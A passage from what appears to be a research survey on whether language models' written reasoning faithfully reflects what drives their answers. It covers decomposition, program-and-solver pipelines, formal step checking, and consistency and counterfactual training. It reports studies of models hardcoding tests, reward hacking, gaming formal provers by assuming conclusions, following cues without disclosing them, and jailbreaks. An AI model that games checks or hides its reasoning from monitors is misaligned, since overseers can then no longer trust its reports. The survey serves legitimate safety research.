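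Christian and Mazor found a bias at the final step too. In disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. They argue that isolation at least makes it visible when the model overrides the copy, because the copy's verdict is recorded. They measured decisions but did not test whether the models' written reasoning was faithful.

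### Tasks that do not divide

The method also needs subquestions that make sense on their own. Suppose the coding agent from earlier delegates the date function to a fresh copy that gets a description of the function but not the tests. The copy can't hardcode answers it has never seen. But if the function then fails a test, finding the bug requires looking at that test, which makes hardcoding possible again.

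In theory, everything divides. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that a model can carry out any computation through nested calls to itself, each in its own context. If the input has $n$ tokens and the computation takes $T$ steps, each context needs only

$$n + O(\log T)$$

tokens. This is a large saving in memory for long computations, but it does nothing to keep out a cue. The $n$ is the whole input, which every call has to be able to read, so a cue in the prompt would be in view each time. The construction may also require impractically deep nesting.

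### Can training remove the cost?

Recent work gives the 2023 team's hope some support, though mostly for a different kind of decomposition. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write subproblems, solve them and then solve the original problem. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged 42.7% on competition mathematics with ordinary chain of thought and 40.2% with decomposition. After training on each method separately, it averaged 37.5% with chain of thought and 46.1% with decomposition.

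The 8.6-point advantage overstates the benefit of decomposition, because training made the ordinary chain of thought worse. Trained decomposition scored 3.4 points above the untrained model's chain of thought, and in a longer run on harder problems the two trained methods finished only 1.4 points apart. Still, decomposition went from slightly behind the ordinary chain of thought to slightly ahead of it.

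Liang and colleagues, however, trained a model to do something closer to chain-of-thought decomposition than to factored decomposition. The model solves all the subproblems in one context that includes the original problem, so the context would also include any misleading suggestion in that problem. They report accuracy and do not test for faithfulness. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the solver the original question along with the subquestions.

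Their training also exposes a problem with doing this in isolated contexts. They had to require at least three subproblems, because without a minimum the model stopped writing useful ones and went back to solving the problem directly. They reward a set of subproblems if it leads to a correct solution. If the solver couldn't see the original problem, a similar reward would favour a model that works out the answer first and puts it in a subquestion. The final answer would then depend on the subanswers, as the editing tests require, but the reasoning that produced it would stay hidden.

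A small experiment by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence for isolation itself. They trained tiny models from scratch to decide who wins from a given position in Go on a 4×4 board, using the search records of an exact solver. The chain-of-thought model named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but only 81.6% of its answers were both right and backed by a valid proof. For the model that examined each position in a separate context, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Isolation did not reduce accuracy here, and the written steps supported the answer more often. However, a valid proof is evidence of correct reasoning, and these models learned from records in which the solver had already divided the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained a larger pretrained model on logic puzzles, they included the original puzzle in every call.

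Repeating the subquestions is another way to recover accuracy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves, with a separate call for each move. Several calls attempt the same move, and the system accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

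$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, that is 99.9%. Voting doesn't help when a subquestion lacks the information needed to answer it. Meyerson and colleagues specified the division into moves in advance and leave open how to find good divisions automatically. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that divisions models make for themselves can be unstable.

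### Decomposition in current agents

Many systems now split work between contexts for reasons other than faithfulness. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) has a model call itself on pieces of a prompt too long to read at once. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces a problem to self-contained questions so that old reasoning doesn't accumulate and interfere. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can start subagents, separate model runs that handle part of a task. According to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), people mostly use these to work in parallel rather than to keep information apart.

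Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 faithfulness tests on a current reasoning model or agent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, cites the result only as background. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent with subagents reasons more faithfully than one without.

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the main agent and its subagents share the same opening context, so a cue placed there would reach all of them. In systems that isolate subagents, the main agent doesn't see their intermediate work. A monitor that reads only the main agent's transcript wouldn't see it either, and could miss a subagent that hardcoded its part of the program.

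## Writing the reasoning as a program that computes the answer

Factored decomposition leaves the final choice to the model, which can disregard the subanswers, as it did in the vampire question. A developer can prevent this by having the model write its reasoning as a program and taking the program's output as the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that works this way. The paper's first version called the pipeline "faithful-by-construction", although that name fits only half of it.

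### A word problem in two stages

In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a mix of plain-language comments and code. A deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same program, then runs the code. In one example, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that, and the question asks for Royce's time in minutes. The model splits this into subquestions, notes which ones depend on others, and writes a line of code for each. Slightly shortened, its output is:

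```python
# 1. How many minutes does Rob take?
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
# 2. How many minutes does Royce take? (depends on 1)
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
# 3. Final answer (depends on 2)
answer = minutes_royce
```

A Python interpreter runs this program and returns 280, a number the model never writes. In an ordinary chain of thought for the same problem, the model did not convert the hours to minutes, then got the sum wrong and answered 120.

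Suppose the model misreads the problem and adds the 40 minutes before doubling. It writes `(minutes_rob + 40) * 2`, and the interpreter returns 320 without an error, because the code is a valid program for a slightly different problem. The code still shows exactly how the pipeline got from that reading to 320.

Other tasks need other solvers. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model recalls the two densities, writes them as facts in the logic language Datalog, and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the apple is denser. For a kitchen robot, the model writes the goal, and a planning program finds the actions to reach it.

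### Accuracy in 2023

Lyu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Codex, an OpenAI model that the company withdrew in March 2023. The program method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. Five of them show the range:

| Dataset | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Date Understanding | 51.3% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
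| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 42.0% | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| SayCan (robot plans) | 82.5% | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 63.9% | 72.5% | 63.0% |

With a majority vote over 40 outputs, the gain shrank to 2 points on GSM8K but grew to 26 points on CLUTRR.

Much of the benefit came from the solver doing work that Codex did badly. When Codex wrote a program but had to predict the output itself, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. On StrategyQA, the method did slightly worse than answering without reasoning. Among the StrategyQA questions that only ordinary chain of thought got right, 29% of the program method's errors were syntax errors. The team also points out that many StrategyQA questions are hard because of the facts they require, which a solver can't supply.

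### What the solver guarantees

The answer follows from the code. If $C$ is the program and $s$ is the solver, then $A = s(C)$, so in the notation of Jia and colleagues

$$H(A \mid C) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(P;A \mid C) = 0$$

The chain is sufficient and complete, and any edit that changes the program's output also changes the answer. Other methods try to train the model to make its answer depend on its reasoning, whereas here the solver enforces that dependence. This holds for every program, even one whose only line is `answer = 320`, so a perfect score on an editing test results from the pipeline and isn't evidence about the model.

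The guarantee doesn't cover the program's comments. Lyu and colleagues didn't enforce a match between comments and code in their main experiments, so a comment could describe the right calculation while the line below it does the wrong one. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the solver produces its output. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, sometimes uses a language model to turn the solver's result back into words, and that model could misreport the result.

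*Logic-LM* claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", meaning that the code matches the question. Researchers who translate text into formal languages often call this match faithfulness too, but it is a kind of accuracy. The model's reasons for translating a question accurately or inaccurately may not appear anywhere in the code.

### The opaque part moves into translation

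The main objection to the method is that the solver makes only the easier step, computing the answer, transparent. Lyu and colleagues concede that the harder step, translating the question into a program, "is still opaque". If a user says the answer to the shingling problem is probably 320, the model could add the brackets that produce 320 without mentioning the user. If a user thinks apples sink, the model could give a density of 1.2 instead of 0.75. As in the oil-spill example, the cue would change the argument itself, and the solver would then execute the changed argument perfectly.

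Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for a related problem in newer models. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into axioms in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks proofs, and then prove or refute a conclusion. Lean checks only the proof, so a model could succeed by writing axioms that misstate the premises but make the proof easier.

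In one condition, the team asked the models to prove each conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. If both attempts succeed, at least one translation must be wrong, unless the problem itself is contradictory. After the team excluded faulty problems, both attempts succeeded on very few of those left in FOLIO, the larger of the two datasets. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming here, though they warn that their checks could miss some.

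The result changed when they split the work into two stages and told the model not to alter the axioms from the first. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the team analysed, it had assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 did this only once, but some of its translations were already wrong in the first stage, and comparing the stages can't reveal those errors.

In one problem, the premises describe a win at a place and an event held there, but give no rule connecting the two. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as a win at the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading, and Lean accepted the proof. The Lean code shows which reading was used, but the reason appears only in the free text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote beforehand. An auditor who wants to know why a reasoning model wrote a particular program therefore has to rely on an ordinary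 chain of thought, which may not be faithful.

GPT-5 translated the same premise accurately, assumed the conclusion as an axiom and got a valid proof, but reported its answer as "Uncertain". That answer was more honest, but it did not follow from the proof. The guarantee fails when the model rather than the solver gives the final answer.

### Checking ordinary reasoning with logic

Several recent systems let the model reason in ordinary language and use a solver to check the steps afterwards. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translate each step into first-order logic and pass it to Z3, a program that can test whether one formula follows from others. Suppose a benefit is open to anyone under 21 who lives with a parent, and Charlie, whose birth year is 2005, lives with his father. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so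 a language model proposes the missing premise:

$$\forall x, y.\;\; \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x)$$

With this premise, the step follows. A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if the system finds no premises that support it, or if the system can't express it in logic.

A formula can easily mean slightly less than its writer intended. The premise in Feng and colleagues' example only sets an upper limit of 18. If the step said "at most 15", Z3 would classify it as unsupported but not contradicted, because Charlie could be 14, which satisfies both. Feng and colleagues claim incorrectly that the premise would contradict the step.

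On small logic puzzles, 45.2% of chains passed every check. Of those that passed, 94.1% had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all chains. On tax-law questions, only 15.2% passed, and 87.0% of those were right, compared with 80.0% of all chains. Without the premises that a language model added, at most 3.3% passed on any dataset, so nearly every pass depends on them. A second language model judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises for tax law to be acceptable.

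Passing the check is evidence that the chain contains a valid argument, given those premises, but not that the argument produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would have passed, although the network got the sum another way. These checks assess correctness, and they support faithfulness less strongly than Lyu's pipeline does, where the code at least computes the answer.

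They also inherit the translation problem, because translating a step can remove the error they are meant to catch. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from human-checked mathematical solutions and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. Many translations of invalid steps were provable, which means that the translator had removed the error. In one case, a system changed an unknown $x$ from a real number to a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the assumptions became contradictory, and any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

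The four specialised translators did this often. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, did it most often of the four on the three harder datasets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2 did it less. Cornish and colleagues think the behaviour is probably a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean proofs. Their test gives only a lower bound on mistranslation, since a system that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would pass it perfectly.

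*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows the same asymmetry. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One cause was a loop that revised the Lean code until it compiled, which sometimes fixed the student's mistake.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Beyond the Library* (2026) has one model translate the Lean code back into English without seeing the original, and another compare the result with the original. *SymDiag* (2026) tries to separate translation errors from reasoning errors before marking a step as wrong. *Prove What You Can* (2026) leaves out any step it can't formalise or prove, without penalising the model for it. The first two still require some judgement about whether two texts mean the same thing, which *Beyond the Library* leaves to language models.

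Mistranslation matters more when a solver's results are used in training, because the model gets credit for reasoning it didn't write if the translator repairs bad steps. Feng and colleagues used their solver's results to select training examples, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) includes the solver's signals in the reward.

### Why a program is still better evidence than free text

Code has an exact meaning, which rules out some kinds of unfaithfulness. In the triangle problem, the chain set the hypotenuse to 16 cm and still reached the right perimeter. A program with the same error would get the perimeter wrong, because the interpreter would use the 16 when computing the total.

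Anything that influences the answer must appear in the program, for example as a misplaced bracket, a false density or an extra axiom, and a reader who knows the subject can look for it. Lyu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to inspect chains that had led to correct answers. The crowdworkers rated over 90% of the chains fully correct for the arithmetic problems and robot plans, but 66.7% for StrategyQA. One StrategyQA chain reached the correct answer, that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, after the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

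This reply to the objection is convincing when a question has one correct translation that a reader can recognise. It is much weaker when several translations are defensible, because a cue can then determine which one the model chooses without making any line look wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a system called LINC that takes a majority vote over several translations. Voting helps with random errors, but not with a cue that biases every translation the same way.

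Rerunning the program with different numbers doesn't show whether the user's suggestion influenced it either, because that tests only this program, not what the model would have written for a different prompt. The developer still has to remove the suggestion and have the model translate the question again. But two short programs are easier to compare than two essays, and if a bracket appears only when the user suggests 320, and does so over repeated runs, that is strong evidence that the suggestion influenced the program.

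### Tasks that resist translation

Ordinary language leaves many facts unstated. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. Given that Harry read *Walden*, a solver can't conclude that he gained knowledge unless someone also encodes that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. When such a fact is missing, either the proof stops or a language model has to supply the fact.

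Writing the reasoning as a program helps less with tasks that call for judgement. A program for loan decisions could give each fact about the applicant a weight and compare the total with a threshold. The arithmetic would be transparent, but the model would have chosen the weights, and they could be biased. Open-ended writing usually has no single answer for a solver to compute, and many of the considerations are not statements that could be true or false. *LeanSide* reports a difficulty of this kind even in mathematics, where vague steps sometimes became stronger claims than the student had meant.

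Long agentic tasks are difficult for this method because nobody can describe the whole situation formally in advance. Lyu's kitchen robot could only find, pick and put. A coding agent in an unfamiliar codebase keeps learning new facts and revising its goals, so it would have to keep rewriting the formal description, and each revision would be another opaque translation. The agent's output is itself a program, but that doesn't show why the agent wrote it that way. For example, a hardcoded date function runs exactly as written, and anyone can see its three special cases. Readers can't tell from the code whether the agent hardcoded them because it couldn't write the general calculation or because it had read the tests and knew that three cases would be enough.

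## Training for consistent answers and explanations

In consistency training, the developer collects a model's responses to related prompts, such as a prompt with and without a cue, and trains the model until the responses agree.

Researchers use "consistency" for three goals. The first is giving the same answer with and without a cue. A model fails at this if it switches from Jupiter to Mars when the prompt mentions the professor. The second is giving the same reasoning with and without a cue. A model fails at this if it answers Jupiter both times but argues from rotation times in one chain and from Jupiter's size in the other. The third is giving explanations that agree with the model's answers to related questions. A model that says small planets turn faster, and then says Saturn has a shorter day than Mercury, is inconsistent in this sense even without a cue.

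### Training on reasoning written without the cue

Chua and colleagues aim for consistent reasoning. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), would handle the professor's hint like this:

1. Ask the model which planet has the shortest day, without mentioning the professor, and save the whole response. Suppose it writes that Jupiter turns once in about ten hours while Earth and Mars take about a day, and answers Jupiter.
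2. Add the line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Mars. The method picks the cued option at random, so on some questions the professor will be right.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the response from step 1 when it sees the prompt from step 2.

If $y$ is the response that the original model $\pi_0$ wrote to the clean prompt, the loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning, computed on the cued prompt:

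$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p_{\text{cued}},\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid p_{\text{clean}})$$

Nobody has to know which planet is the right answer or check any step of the reasoning.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half with a chain of thought and half without, plus 10,000 general instruction-following examples. The only cue in training was a user's suggested answer, phrased in 64 ways and placed at varying points in the prompt. They also trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without the cue, to separate the effect of the cue from that of extra fine-tuning.

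They then tested the models on datasets not in the training data. The biased reasoning rate is how much more often a model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. For "Are you sure?", the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user asks that question. For answer order, it is how often the model's verdict changes when the options are swapped.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
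|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square beside the right answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Answer order | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

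The rate fell by 86% for the trained cue and by 37% on average for the others. Fine-tuning alone explains part of the drop, since the control accounts for 7 of the 20 percentage points on the trained cue and 5 of the 16 on the others. Varying the wording of the suggestion also helped. With a single version, the average reduction on the other cues was only 20%.

The two weakest results probably have different causes. Chua and colleagues suspect that a written argument leads the model to copy its flawed steps, whereas most of the other cues only point to an option. Answer order has no text for the model to learn to ignore, and no clean prompt can be written without it because the options always appear in some order. The training also did not improve consistency across paraphrases of the same question.

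BCT reduced the biased reasoning that is hardest for a reader to catch. The team reviewed GPT-3.5's chains on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by hand and found that 27.2% argued coherently for a cued wrong answer. BCT lowered this to 15.1%. Accuracy without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%.

### Removing an influence and hiding it

If the training works on the planet question, the professor no longer affects the answer, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention her is accurate. BCT can therefore make reasoning more faithful by changing how the model answers, without making it more likely to disclose what influenced it. Hase and Potts instead reward chains of thought that state the cue's influence.

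This training is a problem if the cue still influences the model afterward. The model wrote every training chain without seeing the cue, so none of them mentions it. The loss therefore penalizes a chain that says "the professor thinks it's Mars, but she is mistaken", even though that chain is honest and reaches the right answer. Training discourages both following the cue and mentioning it, and the model may learn not to mention cues in more situations than it learns not to follow them.

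Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On cues that were not in the training data, BCT cut the share of answers that followed the cue from 10% to 2.5%. Among answers that still followed the cue, the share whose chain of thought acknowledged it fell from 8% to 4%. So although the acknowledgment rate halved, the number of answers per 1,000 that followed the cue without acknowledging it fell from about 92 (100 minus 8) to about 24 (25 minus 1). That looks like a good trade for a developer who will not train the model any further.

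BCT made unacknowledged cue-following more common when the team went on to reinforcement learning with a flawed reward that favored the wrong answer the cue pointed to. Such responses made up 99% of the total with BCT and 88% without it. After BCT, the model relearned to follow the cues in over 99% of its answers, and only 1% of its chains of thought mentioned their influence, compared with 11% without BCT. The result comes from one small model and a reward designed to be exploited, but a coding agent whose tests reward hardcoding is in a similar position.

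### Matching activations or answers instead of text

Later methods use targets other than text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) matches the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's view because the user holds it, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

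They first tried copying the clean prompt's activations into the model while it read the cued prompt. On MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion from the user, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time with this substitution and 49% without it. Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build the same effect into the weights by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{cued}}) - h_{0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right\|^2\right]$$

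where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. Training on every token was unstable, so the loss covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end. After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, well short of the 86%.

Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT was much stronger against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, though the model also refused more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemini with its thinking mode off, so these results describe its answers and are little evidence of whether its written reasoning is faithful. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies both methods to reasoning models, and its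 BCT targets include the chain of thought.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues added two variants in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), one that matches attention patterns and one that matches hidden states in the layers between attention steps. They found that the best method depends on the threat. For example, BCT worked well when an attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply, while methods that match internal representations either failed or also suppressed harmless behaviour.

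Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), aims only for consistent answers. Suppose the model answers Mars in 10 of 16 attempts when the professor is in the prompt and in 2 of 16 when she isn't. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that bring the two rates together and doesn't score the reasoning. A chain can discuss the professor without losing reward, so the method avoids BCT's direct pressure not to mention her. The paper concedes that rewarding only outputs doesn't guarantee against obfuscation. Rate matching also doesn't need a clean prompt, because it can compare any set of related prompts, so it could be usable for cues like answer order.

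### Consistently wrong

All of these methods take the model's own behaviour as the standard. Suppose the model wrongly answers Mars when asked without any cue, and the professor correctly says Jupiter. BCT will train the model to repeat its argument for Mars even when the prompt includes the professor's answer. The chain might be perfectly faithful, but the model would get the answer wrong by ignoring her.

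In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured this drawback by training two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching on the same questions. All four methods made the trained cue less effective. But on questions the models got wrong without help, a cue naming the right answer lost about as much influence as one naming another wrong answer. Even when the team used the correct labels to choose BCT's training targets, the model didn't learn to tell good cues from bad ones, and mostly just ignored both a little less.

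The improvement also depended on the cue's position. In the main training runs, every cue came before the question. When the team moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following. Training BCT with cues in several positions, as Chua and colleagues had done, helped when the cue came at the end but halved the effect on Llama when it came first. Rate matching on Llama held up best. Its good scores on Gemma came partly from the model's tendency to answer D, which made up 54% of its clean answers and made it look resistant to any cue that named another letter.

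Gupta and colleagues also studied a small set of attention heads that carry cues to the answer in the original models. After training, they reset those heads to the values they would have had without the cue, which corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training therefore seems to have reduced the cue's influence without removing the mechanism for following it, which might help explain why Turpin's model relearned its cues so thoroughly. The models in this comparison answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning, so the results can't show whether rate matching keeps chains of thought more faithful than BCT does.

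The problem is more serious when a model's clean behaviour is already bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied seven consistency methods. ACT cut the rate of reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points and BCT by 48.5 in models trained to reward-hack, including by hardcoding tests, but ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 points in models trained to be sycophantic. BCT raised sycophancy in those models by 10.0 points on average, but its effect varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.

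Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models were already sycophantic, so even the clean responses often contained the problem. But the clean prompt in their published example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no answer from the user to agree with, so existing sycophancy can't fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, clean responses can contain the problem and need to be checked before they are used for training. Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak examples where the model had refused the clean request, so a person or program had to judge their clean responses too.

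### Explanations that agree with other answers

Explanation-consistency fine-tuning doesn't require a cue. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) motivates the method with the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then says penguins can't. Either statement might be fine alone, but a reader who believed the explanation would wrongly predict that the model would say penguins can fly.

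To build their training data, they first had GPT-4 read a question and its explanation and write follow-up questions that the explanation should answer, such as whether penguins can fly. Claude 2 then answered these questions, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on this data and scored the explanations on precision, as in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, with a language model as the reader.

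Precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Average accuracy also rose by two to three points, so LLaMA-2 may have gained partly by learning from stronger models. When LLaMA-2 generated all its own training data for one dataset, StrategyQA, precision improved by 4.4% in relative terms, compared with about 10% with the stronger models' help, and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

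Training raised this score both by making the model's explanations more careful and by changing its other answers to fit the explanations it already gave. For a question about the release order of two Marvel films, the explanation stayed essentially the same, but its score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model now answered the related questions in line with it. This kind of change is an improvement when the explanation is true, but a consistent answer can also be false, as in the method's own bird example, where the consistent answer is that penguins can fly.

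Chen and colleagues treat consistency as separate from faithfulness, and the professor example shows why. Suppose the starting explanation is the one the model wrote under the professor's influence, that Mars has the shortest day because it is small and light. GPT-4 might ask whether Mercury or Saturn has the shorter day, and Claude 2, told to stay consistent with that explanation, would say Mercury. A model trained on many such examples would get both questions wrong. Its explanation would predict its answers very well without mentioning the professor.

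## Rewarding reasoning that reveals what drives the answer

If a professor's opinion still sways a model's answers, the developer can try to train the model to admit it. But the model can learn to write such an admission whether or not it is true. To reward only true admissions, the developer has to compare the chain of thought with the model's behavior.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts make this comparison in a method they call Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST). For the planet question, it would work like this:

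1. Write two versions of the prompt, one with the line about the professor and one without it.
2. Run the model on both. Suppose it answers Mars with the line and Jupiter without it.
3. Give another model, the simulator, the prompt that mentions the professor, along with the chain and answer it produced. The simulator predicts how the model answered the prompt without her. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right, which here means Jupiter.
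4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the chain. The new chain must argue for Jupiter, state that the model will switch because of the professor, and end with Mars. The simulator tests each rewrite, and the copy gets up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model towards the faithful chain and away from the unfaithful one, then repeat from step 2 for up to six rounds.

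If the professor made no difference to the answer, a rewritten chain has to state that instead. CST therefore discourages false admissions as well as omissions, but it doesn't penalise the model for following the professor.

Let $p$, $c$ and $a$ be the cued prompt, the chain and the answer, and let $a'$ be the model's answer to the other prompt, $p'$. The score from a simulator $g$ is

$$F = \mathbf{1}[\,g(p, c, a, p') = a'\,]$$

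which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chain helped or misled the simulator, compared with one that can't see the chain, the example gets a weight $R$ of 5 in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(c^+, a^+ \mid p) \;-\; \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c^-, a^- \mid p) + \epsilon\big)$$

The plus signs mark the faithful example and the minus signs mark the unfaithful one. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm stable. A rewrite must keep the original answer, so it differs from the chain it replaces only in its reasoning. The penalty on unfaithful chains may have little effect. If $p_\theta$ is the probability of a whole chain, as the formula implies, it is close to zero for any long chain, so the penalty nearly vanishes. In early experiments, changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 made little difference.

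In one example, gpt-oss-120b was asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment in the prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model wrote only that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the force would double, wrote that the comment's answer "seems wrong physically", and chose it anyway because of the comment. The answer is still wrong, but a reader can now tell what the model would have answered without the comment.

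### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

The gain of 35 "accuracy points" on cues reported in the paper's abstract is a gain in G-mean. With gpt-oss-120b, the G-mean rose by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of swayed answers after training, up from 12%, with a false positive rate below 3%. The simulator without access to the reasoning chains did not improve, so the gain came from the text of the reasoning.

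Hase and Potts tested models of up to 235 billion parameters. On cues not used in training, the G-mean rose from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B and from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B. Training gpt-oss-20b on exam questions also helped on science, ethics and medical questions, by 28 to 47 points. CST usually lowered task accuracy by one or two points.

Prompting for faithful reasoning worked much less well than training for it. The best of four prompts described exactly how the simulator would test Qwen3-235B, and it raised the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

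On the more varied counterfactuals written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. Part of that gain was unrelated to the reasoning. On an ethics dataset and a law dataset, the simulator also improved without the chain, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. The chain's contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3.0 on a set of questions about justice. There was no gain on MMLU.

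The rewriting in step 4 saved a lot of time. Hase and Potts compared it with reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight chains per question and relied on some of them being faithful. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten, so they claim that rewriting is five times as efficient. Rewriting also did better on new cues (81% against about 67%) and barely changed the length of the chains, while reinforcement learning lengthened them from 137 words to 187. For the varied counterfactuals, though, rewriting succeeded only 70–80% of the time, so Hase and Potts combined it with sampling 16 chains per question.

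CST failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, even when the model was trained on the same cues. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such cues and tested it on new questions containing them. The model fitted its training data perfectly, but its G-mean on the new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' known trouble with negation may be responsible.

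### Teaching admission before reinforcement learning

CST aims for accurate reports about cues in general. Turpin and colleagues had the narrower aim of getting a model that learns to cheat during reinforcement learning to do so openly. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), applies ordinary supervised training before the reinforcement learning.

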